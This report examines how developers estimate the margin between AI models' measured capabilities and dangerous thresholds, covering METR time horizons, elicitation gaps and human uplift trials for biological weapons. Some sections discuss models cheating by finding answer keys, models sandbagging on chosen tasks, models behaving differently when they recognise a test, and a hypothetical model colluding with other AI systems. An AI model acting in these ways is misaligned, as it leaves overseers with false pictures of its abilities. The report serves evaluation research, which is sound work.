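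Suppose the query most likely to produce the harmful answer has a one in 10 million chance of doing so in a set of 100 queries, a one in a million chance in a set of 1,000, and a one in 100,000 chance in a set of 10,000. If the highest chance kept rising tenfold with each tenfold increase in queries, it would reach one in 100 in a set of 10 million, though the tester may never have seen the harmful answer.

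The method uses information that is lost when evaluators only report zero failures, but it relies on the pattern continuing far beyond the data. It also assumes that test queries resemble what users will ask. Jones and colleagues hope to get representative queries from past usage or small trial releases. They leave it to future work to check whether the test set captures the rarest cases and to add uncertainty estimates to the forecasts. Without those estimates, a forecast can provide a margin but no bounds on it.

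Testers can also search deliberately for the worst queries. According to the paper, this can turn up failures too rare to matter in practice and miss others because testers try the wrong queries. Forecasting from representative queries is probably better for ordinary use, but testing for misuse still requires a deliberate search.

### How METR fits a time horizon

METR's time horizon combines results from tasks of very different lengths into one number. Its suite has about 230 tasks in about 80 families, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks range from one second to more than 20 hours of human work. METR pays skilled people to attempt each task and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length, so times of two and eight hours would give a length of four hours. If METR has no reliable times for a task, it uses an expert's estimate.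 The AI model attempts each task several times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail.

METR fits a curve to these results, separately for each model. METR (2026) gives the formula in an analysis from March, and we can rewrite it as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The horizon h is the length at which that chance is 50%, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The fitting program looks for the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. Each task in a family of n counts for only 1/√n, so 16 related tasks have the weight of four unrelated ones.

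The curve defined by a model's h and β gives its horizon at any success rate. If h is four hours and β is 1, the model has an 80% chance on one-hour tasks and a 10% chance on 36-hour tasks. If β is 0.5, the curve is flatter, and the 80% horizon falls to 15 minutes although the 50% horizon is still four hours. A developer that sets a threshold in hours therefore has to specify the success rate as well. Even 80% may be too low for an office assistant, while an attacker who can tolerate many failures may need only 10%. A model could pass a threshold set at the 10% rate while its 50% horizon is still well below that number of hours.

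A four-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can work alone for four hours or do four hours' worth of any job. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and the people METR times on them have less background knowledge than someone doing the same work in their own job.

### Why the interval is wide and lopsided

METR calculates its intervals with a hierarchical bootstrap, which simulates drawing a new test. It draws task families at random, so some may appear more than once and others not at all, then does the same for the tasks in each family and the attempts at each task. It fits a new curve to each simulated set of results to get a time horizon, and the middle 95% of these horizons form the interval. Unlike the simple 12-of-40 calculation, this method accounts for related tasks and repeated attempts. The intervals often run from about half the estimate to twice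 the estimate.

The intervals around time horizons are wide mainly because few tasks are near a strong model's horizon. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, counted only 14 samples between one and four hours in METR's original data. Its example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which succeeded on about 60% of the tasks that took one to two hours, yet METR put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes. The model had failed every task of two to four hours, and those few failures lowered the whole curve. METR has since enlarged the suite. When METR (2026) remeasured 14 models with it in January, most of the new estimates fell inside the old intervals. This supports the intervals, but it is little evidence that any single estimate is precise. In a METR (2026) note the same month, one of the method's main authors warned that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

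The intervals are lopsided in hours because the uncertainty is multiplicative. If an estimate of four hours could be off by a factor of two either way, the interval runs from two hours to eight, and its upper end is twice as far from the estimate as its lower end. The imbalance is worse when the estimate is near the length of the longest tasks in the suite. If an artificial set of results happens to leave out most of the long tasks that the model failed, few failures remain to lower the fitted curve, and it can cross 50% far beyond the longest task.

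Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is an extreme case. METR estimated its horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The lower end is about 0.9 doublings below 16 hours, and the upper end is about 1.8 doublings above. If a hypothetical threshold were set at 32 hours, an estimate of 16 would be one doubling below it, but the upper end of the interval would be 23 hours above it. A report that gave only the best estimate would conceal that the test could not rule out a crossing.

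### Modelling choices and cheating

Even with the same tasks and results, the horizon depends on how the analyst fits the curve. Until 3 March 2026, METR's program mistakenly penalized steep curves, which made every fit slightly too flat. For strong models, a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, so correcting the mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

METR then tested other analysis choices on Claude Opus 4.6, whose corrected horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes. Reasonable alternative curves lowered it by up to 35%. Leaving out the public tasks reduced it to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model had done very well on a handful of public machine-learning research tasks. Oddly, with the standard curve, changing every failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success lowered the horizon from 12 hours to nine. A few surprising failures on easy tasks had been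 flattening the curve, which lengthened the horizon.

The human times are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within about a factor of three of the true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The times for the longest tasks in the suite are probably too high, since some tasks rank among the longest only because the person timed happened to be slow. Correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, but METR can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. It found that most reasonable analysis choices still give results inside the published intervals, and it considers task selection a larger source of uncertainty than the analysis.

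Most of METR's alternatives lower the 50% horizon, which widens the margin, but other corrections raise it. METR averages only successful human attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28–47%. Including the uncertainty in human times widened the intervals by 14%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. This is one blogger's analysis, with code written almost entirely by AI, so the exact percentages deserve caution. It is still enough to show that a developer shouldn't assume by default that the published horizons err on the high side.

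Another problem with measuring margins in doublings is that a model three doublings below a threshold could be very far from it or quite close, depending on which time horizons those doublings cover. METR's method assumes that difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian allowed that line to bend and found that tasks taking humans two to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI systems. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian's curves also predicted results on unseen task families better than the version of METR's method they used for comparison.

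Evaluators also have to decide what to do when a model cheats, for instance by finding the answer key instead of solving the task. Suppose that 4 of the 12 successes in the hacking example came from cheating:

| How the evaluator scores the four runs | Score | Upper bound | Bounded margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| As successes | 12 of 40 (30%) | 44% | 6 points |
| As failures | 8 of 40 (20%) | 33% | 17 points |
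| Left out | 8 of 36 (22%) | 37% | 13 points |

In June 2026, METR gave three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored cheating, and did not consider them robust. Counting the runs with cheating as failures gives the widest margin below the threshold, but it is the hardest choice to defend in a rule-out because the model might have succeeded without cheating. If evaluators can't fix the loophole and repeat the runs, they should publish the margin under each scoring rule.

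### Tests near their ceiling

A test is near its ceiling when a model solves almost everything in it. If a model solved every task in METR's suite, its time horizon h would have no best estimate, because a longer horizon would always make the results slightly more likely. If the model failed only a few tasks, those failures would determine the estimate, and some of them may come from broken tasks.

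In that situation, the test can still provide a lower bound on ability, but a margin requires an upper bound, which has to come from tasks the model fails. No task in the suite METR analysed in March was longer than 30 hours, so the suite could not directly test a threshold of 32 hours. The formula still produces a number for that length, but only by extrapolation. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume in advance that longer tasks will follow the relation observed so far. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

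*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* measures what OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can do without writing out its reasoning first. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, so the usual curve fit poorly. The evaluators could only place its 50% time horizon between eight minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The wider range spans almost three doublings. More questions of the same difficulty would hardly narrow it, because Astra would answer most of them correctly too.

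The remedy is harder tasks, and METR has begun to add them. It published its new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the update includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and tasks that are more open-ended. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

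An upper bound requires failures of that kind, but harder tasks bring back other kinds of uncertainty. Few people will spend weeks on a task so that METR can time them, which means METR has to estimate more of the task lengths. Open-ended work also needs human judges, who may disagree. A developer whose threshold lies above the range of well-timed tasks can report a lower bound on its model's capability, but it cannot reliably estimate how far the model is from the threshold.

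## Experiments on how much testers miss

A model that solves 12 of 40 hacking tasks might solve 17 with better tools or a larger computing budget. Researchers measure this difference, called the elicitation gap, by keeping the model fixed and changing how they test it. Their results range from no measurable gain to gains as large as GPT-4 Turbo's with Project Naptime's tools.

### Early estimates

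*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) compares improvements across tests that use different scales by converting each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain, C′/C. C is the computation used to train the model, and C′ is the computation a developer would need to reach the improved score by training alone. For example, Toolformer, a small language model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on several tests of facts and mathematics. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train, so the gain from the tools was more than 20.

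Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues reviewed had a gain above 5, and the extra training typically cost less than 1% of the original training. If a threshold lies at four times a model's effective compute, a technique with a gain of 5 would take the model past it. They therefore suggested a safety buffer, meaning that safeguards start once the model comes within a preset distance of the threshold.

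The paper reports no new experiments, and many of its figures are lower bounds calculated from other papers' results. The gains also depend heavily on the test. Training a model to follow instructions produced a gain above 3,900 on tests of following instructions but none on many other language tests. A gain measured on school mathematics is therefore weak evidence of the gain on hacking.

METR (2024) tested versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks that required a model to act over several steps. With a basic scaffold, the base model, which OpenAI had not yet trained to follow instructions, succeeded on 5% of the tasks. The June 2023 version, which OpenAI had trained further, succeeded on 30%. METR then added tools, better prompts and a second model that picked the best of eight possible actions at each step. The success rate rose to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

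METR tentatively concluded that a model is hard to improve dramatically once its developer has trained it well to act on its own. But METR had no direct access to the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and didn't try many obvious techniques. Two publicly available scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one with the same model, so testers can easily lower a model's score by accident.

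### Computing budgets and repeated attempts

Testers usually measure a model's computing budget in tokens, the fragments of text that it reads and writes. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, studied the effect of increasing this budget. They tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models on five benchmarks, with five runs per task in each of two conditions. In one condition, the model learned whether each answer was correct, and in the other it was told only that its answer had been received. In both conditions, the model could keep submitting answers, and a run counted as a success if any of them was correct.

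| Benchmark | Largest usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Average gain from the larger budget | Average gain from repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 6.4 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 17.3 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 10.4 points |
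| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 14.4 points |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | 14.2 points |

The two kinds of gain come from the same runs, so they can't be added together. The FrontierMath result is also imprecise, because the researchers used only 12 of its problems, which makes 11.7 points less than one and a half problems.

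The starting budget explains part of the difference between benchmarks. Scores on the two programming benchmarks rose little, but their usual budgets were already in the millions of tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* started the same two benchmarks at one million tokens and found that a tenfold increase raised performance by about 25%. The starting budget doesn't explain the HealthBench result, because every model stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens.

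Counting a run as a success if any of its answers is correct assumes the user can recognise the correct one. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25.2 points when the model was told whether it was right and 9.3 when it was not. On HealthBench, models sometimes reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. A hacker can usually see whether an attack has worked, but a novice following laboratory instructions may not know which of ten versions is right. The gap from repeated attempts is therefore probably larger for hacking than for biology, although these experiments did not include biological weapons tasks.

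Larger token budgets do help models considerably with hacking. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* described tests AISI ran with the company Irregular. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5% with two million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points each time the number of tokens doubles. If that pattern continued, the model would reach a threshold of 50% at roughly 650 million tokens. AISI's most expensive run at 50 million tokens cost less than $60, so an attempt with 650 million would cost less than $800 at the same price per token. The curve might flatten before then. If it didn't, a tester who stopped at two million tokens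 would have reported a margin of 45 points, even though an attacker could reach the threshold for a few hundred dollars per attempt.

A fixed token budget particularly distorts time horizons. AISI found that models need more tokens for tasks that take a skilled person longer, so they run out of budget on the longest tasks first. No model completed a simulated attack that takes an expert about 20 hours until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens. For the strongest models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the time horizon for an 80% success rate on hacking tasks from about two hours to 14.

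### Scaffolding and the two ARC-AGI-3 scores

Commercial scaffolds do not always get better results from a model than simple ones. METR uses simple, general-purpose scaffolds to measure time horizons, and sceptics suspected that commercial ones would do better. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared the two kinds. Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold, gave Claude Opus 4.5 a longer horizon than METR's scaffold did in 50.7% of simulated redraws of the test, so neither was clearly better. OpenAI's Codex gave GPT-5 a longer horizon than METR's scaffold did in only 14.5%. Quadrupling Opus 4.5's token budget in Claude Code to 32 million barely changed its result.

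This is good evidence that replacing one competent scaffold with another improves performance only a little on METR's tasks. But it covers only two models, and a scaffold that works well with one model can work poorly with another.

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark run by the ARC Prize Foundation, shows how much a poor fit between a model and the testing software can affect results. Models play unfamiliar two-dimensional games without instructions and are scored on how efficiently they play compared with people. OpenAI was puzzled by the low scores of its GPT-5.6 Sol and examined ARC Prize's harness, the software connecting the model to the games. It found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest messages when the record grew too long, so the model had to work out each game again at every turn.

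OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the company kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them. Sol also wrote only about a sixth as many tokens.

OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize found a similar effect in its own tests of GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two headline scores from the same day: 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's settings. The two runs used different levels of reasoning effort, so the comparison isn't quite fair. When both harnesses used maximum effort, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%, and when both used high effort, they were 54.8% and 99.9%. At maximum effort, the run with OpenAI's settings cost about $17,300, compared with $26,100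 for the standard harness, so a tester could not have found this gap simply by spending more.

ARC Prize keeps the standard harness because it treats every company's model alike. Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the standard harness. The like-for-like comparison was Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%. The higher score is the relevant one for measuring a margin to a threshold, because any customer who can turn on the same settings can get the same performance. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test anything dangerous, but a hacking test that discarded a model's reasoning could be wrong by just as much.

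### Why the gap shifts the margin

Weak elicitation only makes a score too low, so correcting for the elicitation gap moves the whole estimate towards the threshold. If s is the score, g the gap and T the threshold, a capable user can reach s + g, and the margin is T − s − g. The bounded margin is T − U − G, where U is the upper confidence bound on the score and G is a pessimistic estimate of the gap.

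In the example of 12 successes in 40 tasks, with a threshold at 50%, the margin was 20 percentage points and the bounded margin about 6. Suppose better elicitation would add 12 points, roughly the average gain on FrontierMath. The best estimate would then rise from 30% to 42%, and the upper bound from 44% to 56%, which is past the threshold.

If the developer instead widened the interval by 12 points on each side, the best estimate would stay at 30% and the lower end would fall. That would mean the model might be weaker than it seemed, but finding better tools is no reason to think so. Similarly, in the nuclear laboratories' ratio of margin to uncertainty (M/U), a known gap reduces M, and only doubt about its size belongs in U.

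Setting more tasks doesn't correct the shift either, although it makes the report look much more precise. With 120 successes in 400 tasks, the upper bound falls to 34%, and the developer would report a bounded margin of 16 points. Allowing for the 12-point gap reduces that margin to 4 points.

For time horizons, the shift is a ratio. AISI's increase from two hours to 14 is a factor of seven, or 2.8 doublings. If the threshold were 32 hours at the same success rate, the margin would fall from four doublings to 1.2. AISI had estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months using the smaller budget. At that rate, the time left before a model reached the threshold would fall from about 19 months to less than six.

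### Why the gap differs between models

A gap measured once is not a reliable correction for later scores. OpenAI's settings raised Sol's score by 25 points. Adding 25 points to Astra's 62.7% gives about 88%, but Astra scored 98.6% with similar settings and the same effort. Sol's score also rose by a factor of 2.9, and multiplying Astra's by 2.9 gives an impossible 181%. This comparison is rough because Sol's figures come from the public games and Astra's from a partly private set. The gap also varied within a single model. Astra's was 36 points at maximum effort and more than 80 at low effort.

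AISI found that newer models generally gain more from extra tokens than older models do. For models released over the past year, time horizons on hacking tasks appeared to grow about 60% faster with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. A correction estimated from an older model would therefore tend to be too small for a newer one.

For other techniques, it would be too large. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that had the same total budget. On all five benchmarks, newer models tended to benefit less from the ten attempts. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did worse with the ten attempts than with the long one.

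The gap also depends on how much elicitation has already been done. GPT-4's base model gained 25 points from OpenAI's further training, and METR's extra work then added 8 more, though the second figure is uncertain. A developer that tests a half-trained model should expect a much larger gap than one that tests the finished model. Results from earlier models can help the developer choose which techniques to try, but it has to measure the gap again for each model.

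### Refusals, deliberate underperformance and test awareness

A model can also score below its ability because it refuses dangerous requests. Some developers therefore test a "helpful-only" version, which they have trained not to refuse. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, checked eight developers' reports on their 2025 models against the elicitation requirements in the EU's code of practice. Anthropic and OpenAI reported using helpful-only versions. Google reported other methods, such as scaffolds and repeated attempts. The institute found no mention of elicitation methods in the reports from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

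Training a model not to refuse (helpful-only training) may not stop it from sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, explains why. Helpful-only training will probably remove a general reluctance to do harm, because that reluctance will show up during the training. But if the model underperforms only on a few important tasks, the training may never affect that behaviour.

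Developers and other researchers have reported that leading models can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently in it. This matters most for failure thresholds, because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will fail more often in use than in testing. However, models don't recognise tests consistently. When METR ran GPT-5 in Codex, for example, the model often ended by offering more help to a user who did not exist. Even when a model recognises a test, it doesn't necessarily underperform on it.

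*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether evaluators could catch deliberate underperformance. One team trained five models, two of which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. A second team had to identify those two. When it could not train the models, the second team classified only one of the five correctly after up to 160 hours of work. It missed one underperforming model and wrongly flagged all three normal ones. When it could train the models, it classified two correctly.

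Training was much better at restoring performance than at identifying which models had been hiding an ability. Training on a single correct demonstration of the test task restored both underperforming models to full performance. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. This ambiguity matters less for calculating a margin, because the developer can use the score after training whether the model was hiding the ability or just needed an example.

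But training worked only when the demonstrations came from the same kind of task. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) had earlier found that a few good demonstrations often restored performance even when they came from a restricted domain. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers instead of showing them, was somewhat less reliable. The two studies' results probably differ partly because the first team in the later study was trying to defeat the evaluators.

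In both studies, people built the underperformance into the models, and Taylor and colleagues warn that full performance may be easier to restore in such models than in one that developed the behaviour by itself. Both studies also used tests with clear right answers. They had too few models to estimate how often evaluators would succeed, so the detection rate, which evaluators need to rule out a dangerous capability, is still unknown.

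### Whether tests can set an upper limit

Barnett and Thiergart hold that tests cannot set an upper limit on a model's ability, and weak elicitation is only one of their reasons. A model can also learn from material in its prompt, so one that fails every part of a dangerous task might acquire the missing skills while it works. Training the model on demonstrations doesn't establish a limit either, because nobody can demonstrate an ability that humans lack, such as finding a kind of security flaw that no person has discovered.

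Redwood Research argues that a developer worried about human misuse often needs to know only what particular people could get from a model, not everything the model could do. The developer can hire a red team, a group that plays the part of the attackers, and check that the team is at least as capable as they are. Redwood's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors standing in for terrorists who act alone. The contractors probably outnumber such terrorists, and each is probably more skilled, so if the team can't produce a dangerous result, the terrorists probably can't either.

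The two sides partly agree. Barnett and Thiergart make an exception in principle for misuse by amateurs, but they think current evaluations are extremely likely to overlook important threats or fail to draw out enough of the model's ability. Redwood's argument holds only while the model and the conditions of its use stay the same, so the developer has to repeat the exercise as scaffolds and training methods improve. The disagreement about misuse is therefore mostly about whether a particular red team was good enough. Outsiders can investigate this by comparing the team's skills, time and budget with those of the people it represents.

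Evaluators need to state the token budget, because a red team that uses two million tokens per attempt can't show what a criminal group that can afford 50 million could do. A useful claim would be that a team of a stated size and skill, with a stated budget and number of attempts, failed to take the model past the threshold. The claim also weakens with time, because falling prices let more people afford larger budgets.

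Redwood acknowledges that limits on what a model might do by itself are much harder to establish. The red team has to stand in for the model, which may have strategies that no human tester would think of. Redwood gives the example of a developer who divides ten dangerous tasks into five for training and five for testing. If one of the test tasks is secretly colluding with other AI systems and the model fails it, the developer still can't conclude that the model is unable to collude, because it may be underperforming only on that task, which the training never included. Redwood regards how well elicitation works here as an empirical question, while Barnett and Thiergart think that current methods can't answer it. Barnett and Thiergart have the stronger case for now, because the experiments on hidden abilities used artificial models and tasks for which researchers already had correct answers.

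Even for misuse, the red-team argument depends on the developer keeping control of the model. If someone steals the weights, or the developer publishes them, attackers can train the model further and use any technique that appears later. A limit that was sound for customers using the model through the company's servers would no longer apply. Redwood says a developer probably can't assemble a red team that represents the entire machine-learning research community.

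## Human trials and expert judgement on where the threshold lies

Better elicitation makes a model's score more accurate, but the margin also depends on which score counts as significant help to a novice or as automation of a researcher's work. That threshold is often less certain than the model's score, and the evidence for it comes mostly from human trials and expert judgement.

### From words to a number

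In principle, a developer can derive the threshold from a limit on harm. Koessler and colleagues suggest deciding how much risk is acceptable, tracing how an AI system could lead to harm, and finding the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit. Suppose ten groups a year try to make a certain weapon, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of succeeding without AI, or about one success per century overall. If society accepts at most one success every 20 years, AI can raise each group's chance at most fivefold before exceeding that limit. With 20 groups trying, the maximum increase would be 2.5-fold. Nobody knows how many groups there are, and better AI might encourage more to try.

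*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports the conclusions of an expert meeting on such estimates. The error bars are unacceptably large for some risks, and the memo recommends that risk managers use a set of representative harm scenarios instead of estimates in those cases.

In 2025, Anthropic published numerical levels for Claude Opus 4 and the threshold of significant help to weapon makers with basic technical backgrounds. The unit was uplift, the improvement in people's results when they have the model's help, expressed as a ratio. In the model's system card, the report that a developer publishes with a new model, Anthropic put acceptable risk at an uplift of 2.8 or less and significant additional risk at 5 or more. The card also has other tests for the same threshold, each with its own level:

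| Test | Level Anthropic chose | Claude Opus 4's result |
|---|---|---|
| People write a weapons plan with and without the model | 2.8× or less is acceptable, 5× or more is a significant risk | 2.53× |
| Two long virology tasks | Below 50% rules the ability out, above 80% indicates it | 83% and 72% |
| Virology questions with images | The experts' average, 22.1% | Above the level |
| Questions on biological weapons | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | Better on 17 of 33 |

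The model was past the threshold, close to it or well short of it, depending on the test. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, and released it with stricter safeguards. A developer that published only the last result would have reported a margin of ten questions.

Each of these tests also omits part of what the threshold describes. Writing a plan takes no manual skill, no materials and little persistence, and Anthropic said it was unsure how uplift in a test translates to the real world.

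### Uplift trials with small groups

In the uplift trial of Claude Opus 4, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use basic internet resources, and the other groups could also use a Claude model without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25% ± 13%, a group with the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42% ± 11%, and the group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63% ± 13%. Every participant made at least one critical error.

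Claude Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 is 0.27 below the acceptable limit of 2.8, but this small margin depends heavily on the control group's average. If the true average were 22% instead of 25%, the ratio would be 2.86, which is over the limit. By the usual approximation for ratios, the 95% upper bound is about 3.4 if the ±13 is the spread between participants and about 4.0 if it is a 95% interval, so the bounded margin is negative in both cases.

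The control group's score also limited what the trial could show. The control group scored 25%, so even a score of 100% in the other group would have given a ratio of only 4, below the 5× level for significant risk. Anthropic also gave a second level, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means the difference between the two average scores, it could not have been reached either, because the largest possible difference was 0.75. A developer that sets a level as a ratio should therefore check that the test can reach it once the control group's score is known.

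Few developers had run human uplift trials by July 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers that month and listed a trial only for Anthropic.

In its April 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked biologists with PhD-level training to write a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any of which would make the procedure fail. Anthropic's level for notable capability was a group average below 1.8 failures. The 12 people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, missing that level by 2.5 failures.

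Earlier groups, of ten people each, averaged 6.6 critical failures with Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with the older Opus 4.5. The Opus 4.6 users did worse, possibly because they had three days instead of four, or because they happened to be less able. The groups were too small to show which explanation is right. An average is also a questionable measure here, since one flawless protocol could matter more than 11 bad ones. The best protocol in this trial had two critical failures.

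In a second Mythos Preview trial, ten biologists tried to write a plan for a catastrophic biological agent. This trial used a stricter rule, under which a single plan that graders judged both credible and substantially improved by the model would have counted as notable. No plan met that standard, but with only ten participants, the exact 95% upper bound on the success rate is 26%.

Anthropic also asked more than a dozen experts to rate Mythos Preview's uplift from 0 to 4. A median of 2, meaning that the model saves an expert meaningful time, would suggest that it could help with known weapons. Ratings of 4 from at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, would suggest that it could help with novel weapons. The median was 2, and nobody gave a 4. These ratings are closer to the wording of a threshold than a test score is, but they depend on what the raters can judge. Several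 experts found the model most helpful in areas they knew least about, and one of them warned that people may not notice errors outside their own field.

Anthropic was still working out what its threshold for novel weapons meant. In April, the threshold was whether a model could "significantly help threat actors". The company acknowledged that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already did this because they make people more productive in general. It said it had meant a much larger change, comparable to continuous access to a world-leading expert. By July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 described the threshold as a model that could stand in for one of the few specialists whose scarcity now holds such projects back. A model that had already crossed the threshold on a literal reading of the April wording could therefore still be below it on the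 July wording.

### The laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of AI help with laboratory biology, which tested hands-on work. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks modelled on the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

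The main outcome was completing three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people succeeded that the trial provides little evidence about AI's effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, from 6.6% to about 12% of participants, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

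Hong and colleagues then pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI made a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of novices succeed at a task without AI, the best estimate implies that 28% would succeed with it, with an interval from 15% to 52%. The trial is therefore compatible with AI being useless or slightly harmful, and also with AI more than doubling a novice's chances. The estimated probability that AI gave some benefit was 85.5%.

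Other results also point to a modest benefit. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and they finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The upper end of the interval, 2.62, is just below Anthropic's acceptable limit of 2.8, but that limit refers to total uplift, while the trial's figure refers to one typical task. If a project had three such tasks and the gain applied in full to each, 1.42 would compound to 2.9 and 2.62 to about 18. The trial's estimate for completing the core sequence was much lower, at 1.32 with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The tasks left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so even that estimate doesn't cover a whole project.

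The trial is still a useful check on text-only tests. Claude Opus 4, one of the models available to participants, had beaten the experts' average on virology questions and multiplied the scores of written plans by 2.53, but these novices did not make a comparable gain in laboratory work. Levels based on text tests are therefore probably cautious for people with no laboratory training, though they may not be for people who can recognise and correct a model's mistakes.

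Experts had also misjudged how well the novices would do. In a separate forecasting study, specialists and people with strong forecasting records predicted that 12% would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. These forecasts were roughly twice the internet group's actual success rate and five times the AI group's. If a developer had relied on the same people's estimates of how much a model helps novices, its threshold would have reflected the same error.

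None of this gives an upper limit for the models of late 2026. Participants started with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 became available only about two weeks before the trial ended. The models were at least six months old when the results appeared in February 2026. They often produced wrong DNA sequences, which held people back in the assembly task. This may be less of an obstacle now, since newer biology tools make far fewer such errors, according to Hong and colleagues. Novices are also likely to become better at using AI than these participants were after a four-hour introduction. The researchers caution against using their figures as a worst-case estimate.

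Trials like this are too slow and expensive to repeat for every model. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic used automated tests and ran no human trials, because it judged that an earlier model was stronger. Anthropic said it was difficult to state "with full confidence" whether a model passes the threshold for known weapons.

### Asking staff whether a model can replace them

Developers have relied partly on surveys of their own employees to judge whether a model has reached a threshold for automating AI research. In 2025, one of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic reported that all the researchers it surveyed agreed that Claude Opus 4 fell short. According to METR (2026), the surveys for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents each. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* reports that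 one of 18 respondents thought Mythos Preview was already a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. METR also mentions a poll of 130 people in the Mythos Preview model card.

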